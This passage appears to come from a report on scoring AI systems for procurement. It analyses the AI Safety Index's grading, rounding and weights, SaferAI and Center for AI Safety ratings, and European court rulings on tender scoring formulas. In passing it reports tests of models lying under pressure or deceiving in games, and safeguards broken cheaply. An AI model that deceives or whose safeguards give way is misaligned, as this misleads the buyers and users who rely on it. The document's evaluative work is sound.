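To check the correction, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half at random, chose the winner on one half and scored it on the other. The winner scored an average of 2.4 points lower on the second half. After the correction, the average error was 0.7 points. The correction accounts only for luck in the choice of tasks, not for judge errors, variation between runs or training on the test questions, which can add to the uncertainty.

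None of the 14 benchmarks is a safety test, but the same arithmetic applies to any score averaged over a limited number of cases. Suppose ten systems all have a true attack success rate of 5%, and testers try 500 different goals on each. The lowest of the ten measured rates will average around 3.5%. On the absolute scale with anchors at 0% and 20%, luck alone gives that system about 7.5 extra points for robustness. A relative formula also distorts the other systems' scores, because it uses that lowest rate as their reference.

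Halving the winner's expected overstatement takes about four times as many test cases. It is cheaper for a buyer with a shortlist to retest the leading systems on new cases and use only the second result. If the retest still doesn't separate several systems, the buyer can give them the same rank, as Scale Labs allows on its honesty leaderboard, and choose between them on other criteria.

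## Published safety ratings of AI companies

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives nine AI companies letter grades for how responsibly they develop and deploy their systems. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, publishes the Index twice a year. Unlike the leaderboards, the Index rates companies, so a grade doesn't describe any one system. For example, the evidence for xAI included dangerous-capability findings from Grok 4.1, fine-tuning findings from Grok 4.2 and benchmark results from Grok 4.3. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) concludes that the scores are more useful for judging a supplier's governance than for ranking products.

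### How the panel graded

The July 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected evidence from company documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then gave each company one letter grade per domain, though not every expert graded every domain. To get a company's overall score, the institute converts the letters to grade points, averages the experts' grades within each domain, and then averages the six domain scores.

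This is a weighted sum in which every domain has a weight of one sixth. Information Sharing has ten indicators and Existential Safety has four, so an Existential Safety indicator tends to count for more. If a reviewer weights the indicators within each domain equally, each Existential Safety indicator makes up about 4.2% of the total and each Information Sharing indicator about 1.7%.

The Future of Life Institute didn't fix weights for the indicators within each domain, so reviewers could react to events that a formula might have missed. For example, they gave xAI a failing grade on Current Harms and criticised it over reports that its chatbot had been used to undress people in photographs, including minors. But nobody outside the panel can tell how much any indicator counted, and the institute acknowledges a tension between this discretion and consistency. It also keeps the individual grades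 confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how closely the reviewers agreed.

The grading sheets set absolute standards, so adding Mistral in this edition shouldn't have changed any other company's score. But the sheets also showed the companies' evidence side by side, and some reviewers may have compared the companies anyway.

### Two companies in the wrong order

| | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing | Overall score |
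|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 (F) |
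| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 (F) |

Alibaba Cloud has the same letter grade as Z.ai in five domains and a better grade in Governance, the only other domain, yet Z.ai has the higher overall score.

The institute averages the unrounded domain scores and appears to round down when it converts them to letters. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* gives OpenAI's score for Risk Assessment as 2.54, which is closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), but the table shows a C+. An F therefore covers everything from 0 to just under 0.7, while most other grades cover only 0.3 or 0.4 points.

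Suppose Z.ai scored 0.65 for Governance and Alibaba 0.70. Z.ai would get an F and Alibaba a D-, although their scores differ by only 0.05. If Z.ai also scored 1.95 for Current Harms and Alibaba 1.84, both would get a C-. If their scores in the other four domains were equal, Z.ai would lead by 0.06 in total, or 0.01 on average, which is the published gap. These invented scores show that the table needn't contain an error.

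A gap of 0.01 is too small to be meaningful. If five reviewers graded a domain and one of them had raised Alibaba's grade by one step (0.3 points), its overall score would have risen by 0.3 / 5 / 6 = 0.01.

Rounding also affects the headline findings. If the institute rounded to the nearest letter, Anthropic's 2.66 would be a B- and only Mistral would fail, so it could no longer report that nobody beat a C+ or that three companies failed. The report grades OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in the table but a C+ in the text. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), OpenAI scored 2.31 and got a C+, so a drop of 0.03 points lowered its grade in the table.

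### Which places survive other weights

Readers who care more about some domains than others can reweight the table. The sums below, which the institute did not calculate, use the grade points for the published letter grades, from 3.3 for a B+ to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F.

Alibaba's only lead over Meta is on Current Harms, where it gets 1.7 points to Meta's 0.7. Across the other five domains, Meta averages 1.12 and Alibaba 0.48. If Current Harms has a weight of c and the other domains share the rest equally, the totals are

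Meta = 0.7c + 1.12(1 − c)

Alibaba = 1.7c + 0.48(1 − c)

The break-even weight is 0.64 / 1.64, or about 39%, but this is an estimate because the letter grades are rounded. The published overall scores limit the possible hidden domain scores, which puts the true figure between about 38% and 50%. That is at least twice the weight the institute uses, but someone buying a chatbot could justify it, since Current Harms is the domain that deals most directly with how the products behave.

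Fifth, sixth and seventh place depend heavily on how much Current Harms counts. A lower weight would help xAI. Without that domain, xAI's letter grades average 0.54, ahead of Alibaba at 0.48 and Z.ai at 0.34, though the hidden scores could still put the three in a different order.

The top of the table is much more stable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a higher letter grade than all six other companies in every domain. Rounding down can't give a lower score a higher grade, so their unrounded scores must also be higher. No set of weights can therefore move any of the six into the top three.

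Among the top three, Anthropic leads in every domain except Risk Assessment. OpenAI leads there by at most 0.24, because Anthropic's C+ required a score of at least 2.3. If the other domains share the remaining weight equally, OpenAI ranks first only when Risk Assessment has at least two thirds of the total weight. Google DeepMind doesn't have a better letter grade than OpenAI in any domain, so OpenAI's second place is also fairly secure.

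The division between the top three and the rest and Anthropic's first place are therefore meaningful, at least for readers who accept the panel's grades. Meta's fourth place holds under moderate changes in the weights. Z.ai and Alibaba are effectively tied. According to American Bazaar, Sabina Nong, who works on the Index, saw two similar clusters in the previous edition, with three companies leading and five on the next tier.

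Comparisons between domains are less reliable because different reviewers graded different domains. The institute calls Existential Safety the weakest domain across the industry, but some of the difference could come from stricter reviewers.

### When silence earns an F

Reweighting can't correct for information the panel didn't see. The institute relies mainly on public information and says this makes it difficult to tell poor transparency from poor safety practice. In Risk Assessment, it found little or nothing to assess for Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, and all four got an F. A company that tested its model thoroughly and published nothing could get the same grade as one that did no testing.

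Grading this way is reasonable because a buyer can't rely on tests it knows nothing about, and companies with bad results would have a reason to hide them if silence earned an average mark. But it means the Index measures disclosure along with safety, even outside its Information Sharing domain. The reviewers disagreed about silent companies. In Governance, some found little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation against whistleblowers.

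A company's disclosures can also make it look safer than it is, because the institute can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. The institute says its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to measure. It left out spending on security for model weights, the files that contain a trained model, because companies rarely publish those figures.

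Completing the institute's survey is one of the 37 indicators, so a company that ignores it can lose credit on that indicator and leave gaps in the evidence for others. Z.ai completed the survey and Alibaba didn't, which alone could explain the 0.01 difference between their scores, but this is impossible to check because the grades are confidential.

Another indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. A company could reject that policy and still sell a safe chatbot. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risks and that its reviewers share significant concerns about advanced AI. A panel with other views might have weighed the same evidence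 differently, though this doesn't make the reviewers' grades wrong.

Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises companies for releasing their model weights, which lets customers build in the safety controls they need. The objection has some basis, because one indicator favours companies that prevent users from removing safeguards. However, another gives credit for letting customers run a model privately, which open weights make possible. Z.ai also releases its leading model's weights, and it finished above xAI, which doesn't. Mistral's bigger problems were its lack of a published safety framework and its poor benchmark results. Some outside evidence also suggests that open models are riskier in use. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that they fared worst in a comparison of how models behave as autonomous agents.

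### SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates only the documents in which companies set out how they will manage severe risks. At SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 of these documents on 65 weighted criteria covering how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. Fixed weights make the totals easier to check than those of a panel with full discretion, though choosing the weights still takes judgment.

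The scale is absolute. On each criterion, 0% means the framework doesn't mention the principle and 100% means exemplary implementation, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?* quotes SaferAI's finding that Anthropic had the best rating, 35%. A company that adopted every best practice found in the industry would have reached 53%. Relative scoring would have hidden these shortfalls by giving Anthropic, as the best available, 100%.

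The Index also puts Anthropic first on safety frameworks, with a B-. This is weak confirmation because the institute took its indicators and evidence for that domain from SaferAI, although its own panel did the grading. A framework is also only a set of commitments, and the Index's reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause development unilaterally.

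### The Center for AI Safety's dashboard

The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, tests models directly. Its dashboard's Risk Index, described in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, is a plain average of six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. The tests cover:

- answering hazardous virology questions
- giving in to attacks while acting as an agent
- overconfidence on difficult academic questions
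- lying under pressure, measured by MASK
- deception in text-based games
- harmful actions in text adventures

The Future of Life Institute included the dashboard's results from May 2026 in its evidence. There was no result for Meta's model. For the other eight companies, the two ratings compare as follows:

| | AI Safety Index (higher is better) | Dashboard average (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|
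| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 42.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 57.7 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 54.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 56.3 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 60.2 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 69.3 |

The orders are identical except that Google DeepMind and xAI swap places. The panel had seen the automated test results, which may explain why its reading of documents produced an order closer to theirs than one might expect.

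The swap comes mostly from the virology test, on which xAI's model scored 43.9 and Google's 99.5. That difference accounts for 9.3 of the 10.6 points between their averages. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI also comes mostly from this test, and shrinks from 7.5 points to 0.6 without it. The six tests have equal weights, but virology scores range from 42 to 100 while scores for deception in games range only from 52 to 66, so virology has far more influence on the order.

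Alibaba's average covers only five of the six tests because Alibaba has no result for attacks on agents. To stay ahead of Google in a six-test average, it would have needed a score below about 64.5 on the missing test, and only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models scored that low. Leaving that test out of the dashboard average probably helps Alibaba, whereas missing evidence tends to lower a company's grade in the Index.

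A later test of four models' safeguards also favoured the Index's top two companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, reports that the safeguards of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held, while those of Google's and xAI's were each broken for under $300. Google DeepMind's third place in the Index therefore seems to reflect its published practices more than its model's behaviour. A buyer choosing a chatbot should probably give the direct tests more weight. The Index is more relevant to a buyer signing a long contract, who will depend on models that the supplier hasn't built yet.

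### Pressure to improve

The institute's main argument for the Index is that competition may reward profit over safety. It hopes that making companies' practices visible and comparable will create reputational pressure to prioritize safety. A rating can create this pressure even if its middle rankings are unreliable, because a company can respond to a low grade in one domain without knowing whether it is really fifth or sixth. The institute also gives each company specific recommendations, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy, which are more useful for this purpose than the overall score.

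There is little evidence that the pressure works. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies. More than half of them completed it this time, whereas they showed little or no interest at first. But Tegmark has a stake in the Index's success, and xAI did not complete the survey for the first time since the first edition. Meta rose from a D to a D+ after publishing a more detailed framework, though new laws were also pushing companies to disclose more.

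The top three companies' scores barely changed between the last two editions, falling from 2.67 to 2.66, 2.31 to 2.28, and 2.08 to 2.01. Two new indicators and a new reviewer make even these small falls hard to interpret. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates disclosure, fell from 58 to 40, according to an analysis from Fudan University. Companies might have disclosed even less without the ratings, but there is no comparable group of unrated companies to test this.

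## Court rulings on scoring formulas and weights

A supplier that loses a public tender can sue, unlike a company that dislikes its grade in the AI Safety Index, so judges have had to decide when a scoring formula is bad enough to be unlawful. The leading disputes concern gardening, nursery places and printers rather than AI, but the buyers faced the same choices of scale, formula and weights.

### A price formula that was too flat

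In 2011, the French commune of Belleville-sur-Loire looked for a contractor to maintain its green spaces. It gave price a weight of 50% and scored it out of 20:

price score = 10/3 × (7 − P / P₀)

P is the bidder's price and P₀ is the lowest price offered. The cheapest bid gets 20, and a bid has to cost seven times as much to get zero. The common curved formula separates the same prices much more:

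| Price, as a multiple of the lowest | Belleville formula | Common curved formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 19.3 | 16.7 |
| 1.5 | 18.3 | 13.3 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 10 |
| 7 | 0 | 2.9 |

To beat the cheapest bid, a bid at twice the price must average more than 3.3 points higher on the other criteria under the Belleville formula, and more than 10 points higher under the common formula.

One company won all four lots in a French commune's tender. The prefect, who represents the national government locally, challenged the contracts, and a court annulled them. The commune appealed twice and lost both times. The Conseil d'État (2014), France's highest administrative court, accepted that the formula had reduced the price differences so much that only the other criteria could distinguish the bids.

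The court also stated a general rule that buyers may choose their scoring method, but the method is unlawful if it inherently deprives a criterion of its effect or cancels its weight. The test is whether the best bid on a criterion might then not get the best score, or the most advantageous bid overall might lose. A challenger doesn't have to prove that either actually happened.

Belleville had published its formula, so bidders could have worked out how little price mattered, but the court held that publication makes no difference. This is a demanding rule, because the commune could have ranked the bids in the same order without such a flat formula. As long as no bid cost more than double the lowest, the commune could have given price a weight of one seventh and let the price score fall in a straight line from 20 at the lowest price to zero at double that price. A commentary in the Revue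 générale du droit concludes that a buyer who doesn't want price to count for much should give it a low weight rather than choose a formula that erases price differences.

The court didn't say how flat a formula can be. French judges have also rejected the opposite extreme, a formula that gave the more expensive of two bids zero points no matter how close the prices were. Most formulas fall between these extremes, and a buyer can't tell from the rulings where the limits are.

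A robustness scale could be too flat in the same way. If the scale runs from 0% to 100%, system P's attack success rate of 4% scores 96 and system Q's 6% scores 94. Q then wins overall by 87 to 78, although robustness is supposed to count for half. P's supplier could cite Belleville, but the buyer might reply that most attacks do succeed against some systems, so the scale is less artificial than one that allows for a sevenfold price.

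### Nursery budgets and coloured arrows

French judges otherwise leave buyers a lot of freedom. Maréchal and Morand (2021), in *Marchés publics*, cite a 2011 decision that gaps between scores needn't be proportional to gaps between bids, and a 2013 decision that the best bid on a criterion needn't get full marks.

Maréchal and Morand argue that the second freedom changes the weights. In their example, quality has a weight of 60% and price 40%. The cheapest bid automatically gets 20 out of 20 for price, but the best bid on quality gets only 18. After weighting, the top scores are 40 points for price and 54 for quality, so by their calculation price's real share is 42.6%. This measure is doubtful, because taking 2 points off every bidder's quality score would leave the ranking unchanged. Price gains influence only if a cautious panel also narrows the gaps between the quality scores.

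In the Conseil d'État case *Société Evancia* (2020), a public body in Saint-Malo wanted to reserve 20 nursery places and gave 60 points out of 100 to technical quality. It judged the quality of each nursery's plans partly by the food budget and total payroll. Evancia, which came second, objected to both measures.

The court added to the Belleville rule that evaluators can't use evidence with no link to the criterion. It found a link in both cases. A food budget is one sign of the quality of meals, though it can't by itself show whether they are tasty or nutritious. The payroll may reflect how well qualified the staff are. The court also accepted the use of food costs even though they affected the price per place, which the buyer scored separately.

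The French court's standard is much lower than that of Chouldechova and colleagues, who require red teaming to produce valid measurements. A buyer who scored honesty with a test that mostly rewards knowledge could probably satisfy the court, since the test has some connection with honesty. The test's overlap with a separate accuracy criterion might not be a problem either.

The Conseil d'État's *Commune de Saint-Cyr-sur-Mer* (2022) extended the rule to concessions, in which a company earns its income from running a service or site. The commune was choosing an operator for part of a beach. It assessed each bid in writing on every criterion and summed up each assessment with one of four arrows, ranging from green pointing up (best) to red pointing down (worst). A judge in Toulon annulled the procedure because the commune had not converted the arrows into numbers, which left too much room for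 arbitrary decisions.

The Conseil d'État overturned the Toulon judge's ruling. It held that the judge should only have asked whether the scoring method cancelled the effect of the criteria or their order of importance, and that it did not. The arrows form an ordinal scale, and in one respect they are easier to defend than grades coded from 1 to 4, because nobody is tempted to add them up. But concession rules require buyers to publish only the order of the criteria, not their weights. Arrows and an order of importance often don't determine a winner, so the Toulon judge had a reasonable concern about how much discretion the buyer kept.

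### Utrecht's printers

In April 2011, the Dutch city of Utrecht asked for bids on a four-year printer contract, and Xerox, Océ and Ricoh took part. Manunza reports in *Achieving a sustainable and just society through public procurement* that the best bid on each criterion got 10 points and the worst got 1. Océ came first, Xerox second and Ricoh third.

The city then disagreed with Océ over volume discounts and declared Océ's bid invalid. It recalculated the scores of the other two bids, and Ricoh overtook Xerox although neither had changed its offer. With only two bids left, a scale of this kind gives one of them 10 and the other 1 on every criterion where they differ, however slightly.

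Xerox sued and lost in the first court to hear the case. According to the trade magazine Computable, the judge found that the city had made it clear enough that it might recalculate the scores, and that an invalid bid can't affect the ranking of the valid ones. But the judge added that if Océ's bid had been valid and the contract talks had failed, the original order would have stood and the city would have had to negotiate with Xerox rather than Ricoh.

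The Arnhem Court of Appeal reversed the decision on 9 October 2012. It read the tender documents as a promise to keep the original ranking if the winner dropped out. Computable reports that if the city wanted to recalculate, it should have said so in those documents. The court prohibited the award to Ricoh and ordered the city to meet with Xerox.

Ricoh took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which upheld the Arnhem ruling in May 2014. As Manunza explains, the court held that relative scoring doesn't inherently breach transparency or equal treatment. The city had applied the same method to both companies in the first ranking, so it hadn't treated them unequally by keeping that ranking.

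The courts decided which ranking the city had committed itself to, not which bid was better. If the city recalculates the scores without the invalid bid, the runner-up loses its place through no fault of its own. If it doesn't, an invalid bid helps to decide between two valid ones. On an absolute scale, both rankings would have been the same, so Xerox would have had no reason to sue.

Stilger and colleagues considered the practical risk of reversals very low because buyers rarely disqualify a bid after announcing the ranking. The exception can be expensive, as it was in Utrecht. After the Arnhem ruling, the city withdrew the tender because the lawsuits had delayed it too long, and Xerox sued again. Meanwhile, Ricoh went on maintaining the old machines. Computable reports that this brought Ricoh more than €200,000 in extra income, and that a court later considered it most sensible to continue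 with Ricoh until a new tender was ready.

### Should relative scoring be legal?

Portugal prohibits relative scoring by law, according to Manunza, and requires buyers to publish their scoring method in advance. Most other systems for which there is evidence allow it. In the Netherlands, a University of Twente survey found relative scoring in at least 60% of tenders. In France, the government's legal affairs directorate recommends the common curved formula for price. Manunza says some official manuals, including those of Belgium, Sweden, the World Bank and the United Nations, prescribe methods that favour low prices more than buyers intend.

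Manunza, a professor of procurement law, thinks Dutch courts apply the wrong test when they ask whether the buyer announced its method and applied it equally to everyone. In 2007, the Court of Appeal in The Hague rejected a complaint about relative scoring because the buyer had been open about it from the start. Manunza argues that bidders who know a relative formula still can't calculate their scores, because these depend on bids they haven't seen. A bidder deciding whether to spend more on quality and charge a higher price therefore can't tell which offer would score best or what the buyer wants.

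European law requires objective criteria and effective competition so that the buyer can identify the most economically advantageous bid. Manunza also argues that a formula can't be identifying that bid if an uncompetitive third bid can reverse the order of two others. When Manunza wrote, no one had used the Dutch law's requirement of objective criteria to challenge relative scoring in court.

This second argument seems stronger than the appeal to transparency and equal treatment, because relative formulas treat bidders alike in the ordinary sense. It also fits the Belleville rule, which concerns whether a method could make the best bid lose. But the formula the Conseil d'État rejected was also relative, and the court objected to its flatness, not to its dependence on the lowest price.

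In *Random effects of scoring price in a tender evaluation*, the English barrister Bowsher (2015) explains why few bidders get as far as making these arguments. In one example, a low-priced, low-quality bid from bidder D makes bidder A win instead of bidder B, who drops to third. B could try to have D's bid excluded for being abnormally low or missing a quality threshold. But it is usually too late for B to challenge the formula, because B accepted the evaluation process by taking part.

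Bowsher also sees a problem for state aid law. European rules presume that a competitive tender finds the best economic solution, so the resulting contract contains no hidden subsidy. That presumption is hard to defend if an unrelated bid can change the result.

Buyers defend relative scoring in several ways. Schotanus and colleagues describe one important defense, that ranking reversals are rare, but reject it based on their own figures. It still has some force for withdrawn bids. Maréchal and Morand report another defense, that relative formulas protect transparency and equal treatment, but find it unconvincing when the buyer doesn't have to reveal the formula. They do accept relative scoring, announced in advance, for a buyer who can't describe its preferences precisely. This exception is close to Saaty's argument that people need comparisons before they can set standards, and it suits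 scoring explainability better than scoring printers. A buyer has less need of it if it can examine some existing systems first.

Bowsher has yet to find a price formula that never gives an odd result. That is a reason to test formulas before using them, but they aren't all equally bad. An absolute formula with poor anchors may rank the wrong system first, but a losing rival's bid can't change whether P ranks above Q.

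### Weights and formulas chosen after the bids arrive

Even a good formula can be misused if the buyer chooses it after seeing the bids. Maréchal and Morand give an example in which the weights are fixed at 60% for quality and 40% for price, with both scored out of 20:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | €217,000 | €200,000 | €300,000 |
| Quality score | 18 | 17 | 16 |
| Total, if price score = 20 × lowest / price | 18.17 | 18.20 | 14.93 |
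| Total, if price score = 20 × (lowest + highest − price) / highest | 18.35 | 18.20 | 14.93 |

B wins with the first formula and A with the second. A buyer who has announced only the weights could therefore make either bid win by choosing the formula. Under the second formula, C's price also affects who wins, although C is the worst bid on both criteria. If C had asked for €220,000, A's total would have fallen to 18.18 and B would have won.

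French buyers generally have to publish their weights but not their scoring method, as the Conseil d'État confirmed in the nursery case. Buyers must also reveal the weights of sub-criteria important enough to influence how companies prepare their bids.

The EU Court of Justice has drawn similar lines in three cases. In *ATI EAC* (2005), an Italian transport buyer had published a criterion worth 25 points and listed its sub-headings, but the jury divided the points among them only after the bids had arrived. The court allowed this on three conditions:

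1. The division doesn't change the published criteria.
2. It contains nothing that could have affected the preparation of the bids if bidders had known it.
3. The jury didn't adopt it for reasons likely to discriminate against a bidder.

In *Lianakis* (2008), a Greek municipality had published three criteria in order of priority. During the evaluation, its committee gave them weights of 60%, 20% and 20% and added sub-criteria. The court ruled that a buyer can't introduce weights and sub-criteria at that stage if bidders didn't know about them. In *ATI EAC*, by contrast, the Italian jury had only divided up points within a list that bidders had already seen.

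The second condition is difficult to meet if judges take it literally. Manunza reports procurement researcher Jan Telgen's view that no buyer could ever satisfy it, because knowing the sub-weights always affects how companies prepare their bids. An AI supplier would spend its time differently if it knew that robustness to leaking private data was worth 20 of 25 points rather than 5.

National courts have not been that strict. In *Noot bij Rb. Rotterdam 26 augustus 2021*, Van Wijk and Cornelissen discuss a case in which the buyer, Evides, applied additional weights to elements it had fixed in advance. The Rotterdam court provisionally found that this didn't breach the duty to publish the weights of the criteria, even though bidders couldn't have worked out the exact assessment of one criterion from the tender documents.

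Taylor Wessing's *When is a contracting authority allowed to cancel a procurement procedure* (2025) describes another Dutch dispute, in which a municipality calculated weighted averages without having disclosed that it would. This made the evaluation non-transparent and the bids impossible to compare.

The third European case, *TNS Dimarso* (2016), was about the scoring method. A Belgian buyer gave price and quality 50 points each. It graded quality on a three-step scale and gave every bidder the same grade, so price decided the contract. A losing bidder complained that it hadn't known about the scale.

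The EU court found no general duty to publish the scoring method, because evaluators need some leeway to adapt it to the circumstances. But a buyer can't use the method to change the criteria or their published weights, and in principle has to settle the method before opening the bids. The court left the Belgian judges to decide whether the three-step scale had changed the balance between price and quality.

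The coarse scale here may have kept quality from affecting the outcome, as the flat scale in Belleville did with price. Manunza asks how a court should rule if the buyer uses five steps, or ten, since bidders can still end up with the same grade. The answer can't depend on the number of steps alone. If four AI systems are equally honest, they should get the same honesty score, and the other criteria should decide. A scale is at fault when it is too coarse to show differences the buyer cares about, and judges can't detect that without looking closely at the bids.

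Secrecy also makes the limit hard to enforce because, as Manunza points out, a losing bidder can hardly prove that a method altered the weights if the buyer never had to disclose it. Publishing the method would also let suppliers calculate where an extra point is cheapest to gain. That is the purpose of a tender when the points are for price and quality, but with a publicly available safety test it may encourage suppliers to train on the questions. A buyer might therefore publish the formula and anchors but keep the test items private.

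### Minimum weights for quality

The European Commission's 2026 *Proposal for a Regulation on Public Procurement* would replace three directives with a single regulation. Buyers would generally have to award contracts on the best ratio of price to quality, and quality would have a minimum weight, higher for labour-intensive contracts. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on a text before it becomes law.

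The Commission wants fewer contracts to be awarded on price alone, a practice its evaluation of the current rules found was still widespread. This change would probably affect France less than most EU countries. Maréchal and Morand report that only a small minority of French contracts are awarded on price alone, whereas most contracts in the rest of the EU are.

A minimum weight on its own doesn't guarantee that quality affects the result. In *TNS Dimarso*, quality had a weight of 50% but didn't affect who won. In the tender with a free bid that BTO described, its weight was 75%, and price still determined the winner. A buyer who wanted the cheapest system could meet any minimum and then give every bidder nearly the same quality score. To prevent this, courts would also have to examine the scale, as the Conseil d'État did in Belleville. A minimum for quality also wouldn't protect robustness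 or honesty in particular, because the buyer could give most of the quality points to other features.

### How often scoring methods end up in court

Maréchal and Morand analysed French administrative litigation from 2010 to 2020, covering all three levels of court. They give the share of cases involving each type of problem with criteria:

| Problem | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Failure to inform bidders about criteria or sub-criteria | 7.59% |
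| Irregular scoring method | 6.67% |
| Failure to inform bidders about weights | 5.29% |
| Irregular criterion or sub-criterion | 4.83% |
| Failure to follow the criteria when judging bids | 3.45% |

The 6.67% is a share of court cases, not of tenders. Maréchal and Morand don't give the total number of cases or say whether judges upheld the complaint in each. The smallest total that produces all five percentages is 435, which would mean 29 cases about scoring methods over the whole period, but the true total could be a multiple of that. The five shares add up to only 28%, so most of the cases must have been about something else.

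These figures can't show how common bad formulas are. A case reaches court only if a losing bidder notices the fault, thinks the contract is worth a lawsuit and acts in time. A company that came fourth has little reason to ask whether a different formula would have put the second bid first. Manunza found little Dutch case law on relative scoring, even though most tenders use it. If buyers don't have to publish their formula, some bidders will never learn that they had grounds to complain. The figures can also overstate the problem, because the cases that reach court are likely to involve unusually strange formulas.

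The rulings are also a poor guide to whether the best bid won, since judges test only whether the method was lawful. Utrecht broke the rules by recalculating, but Ricoh may have made the better offer. In Belleville, the Conseil d'État upheld the annulment without calculating who would have won under a steeper formula, so the commune may have lost a contractor it would have chosen anyway.

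## Court rulings on judged quality and suppliers' own claims

Judges could check Belleville's price formula with arithmetic, but they can't check a panel's opinion of a written answer, or a figure that a supplier gives about itself, in the same way. In a public tender for an AI system, scores for honesty and explainability would mostly come from such opinions or figures. The relevant rulings concern electricity, bus services and orthodontics.

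### Electricity from unverified sources

In 2001, the Austrian state invited bids to supply its federal offices with electricity. Price counted for 55% of the score and renewable energy for 45%. Every bidder had to show that it could supply at least 22.5 GWh a year from renewable sources, roughly what the offices used, and earned points for any renewable supply above that amount. Three bidders gave figures, which ranged from 449 to 5,280 GWh a year. EVN and Wienstrom, which gave no figure and asked the highest price, came last on both criteria and challenged the tender.

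The EU Court of Justice ruled in *EVN and Wienstrom* (2003), reprinted in Gjørtler's *Public Procurement*, that a criterion is unlawful if the buyer neither intends nor is able to verify what the bidders tell it. The buyer in that case admitted that it had no technical means of checking whether the electricity came from renewable sources, and it hadn't asked for supply contracts as proof. Buyers have to apply their criteria objectively and uniformly, and they can't do that without knowing whose claims are true. Otherwise, a bidder that carefully worked out a modest figure would lose to one that carelessly claimed more.

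The court accepted some other features of the tender. It ruled that a criterion doesn't need a direct economic value, and it allowed a weight of 45% for one that had none. The buyer also didn't have to prove that the criterion would lead to more renewable electricity. By the same reasoning, a buyer of AI systems could presumably give honesty a heavy weight without putting a monetary value on it.

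But the court found a second fault. Bidders earned points for electricity they could sell to other customers, which was unrelated to the contract and favoured large suppliers. Austria argued that a big surplus made the supply more reliable. The court accepted that reliability could be a criterion, but rejected giving points for the largest possible surplus. A buyer who gave points for a developer's grade in the AI Safety Index could face the same objection, because the grade partly reflects the company's policy positions and models that the buyer isn't purchasing. Points for how the supplier will test updates to the purchased system would be easier to defend.

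Austria had also failed to say which period the figures should cover, and it took the average where a bidder's yearly amounts differed. The court left the Austrian tribunal to decide whether reasonably well-informed bidders would all have read the criterion the same way. A request for "the attack success rate" has the same defect if it doesn't give the number of tries.

If a review body annuls an award criterion, the buyer must cancel the whole tender. It can't drop the criterion and rank the bids on the rest, because bidders prepared their offers for the original criteria. So a buyer who discovers too late that its honesty scores are based on unverifiable claims can't just remove honesty from the weighted sum.

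### Bus companies that marked themselves

In November 2012, the French department of Isère invited bids for bus services outside its towns. Price had a weight of 60%, technical value 25% and environmental guarantees 15%. For part of the technical score, each bidder used a simulation tool to give itself a quality mark between 7 and 9 out of 10. The mark covered such things as punctuality, cleanliness and the "general atmosphere" on board. A mark of 7 earned no points, and a 9 earned 25.

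If the points rose evenly in between, a company that expected to reach 7.5 and said so would have earned 6.25 points, but it could have earned all 25 by claiming a 9.

Autocars Faure came second for one of the routes, sued, and lost twice. The appeal court in Lyon reasoned that Isère had explained the method clearly, and that the winner's mark would later be the reference for its annual quality score and any penalties. This argument has some merit. If exaggeration costs money, a company that expects to fall short has a reason to claim less, so its claim carries some information.

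In *Société Autocars Faure* (2019), the Conseil d'État held that a self-awarded mark deprives a criterion of its effect if the buyer can't verify the mark while analysing the bids, even if penalties apply later. This applies the Belleville rule, because the best bid might not get the best score. By the time a penalty falls due, the more honest rival has already lost. A bidder can also add the expected penalty to its bid price.

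The court had already ruled out two similar methods, according to a commentary by the law firm Seban & Associés (2019). One scored bidders on the amount of penalties they said they would accept. The other relied on bidders' own estimates of their turnover over the life of a concession.

Seven years after the tender began, the Conseil d'État set aside the Lyon judgment and sent the case back. It didn't decide whether Autocars Faure should have won or was entitled to the €940,782 it had claimed.

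### Developers' own test results

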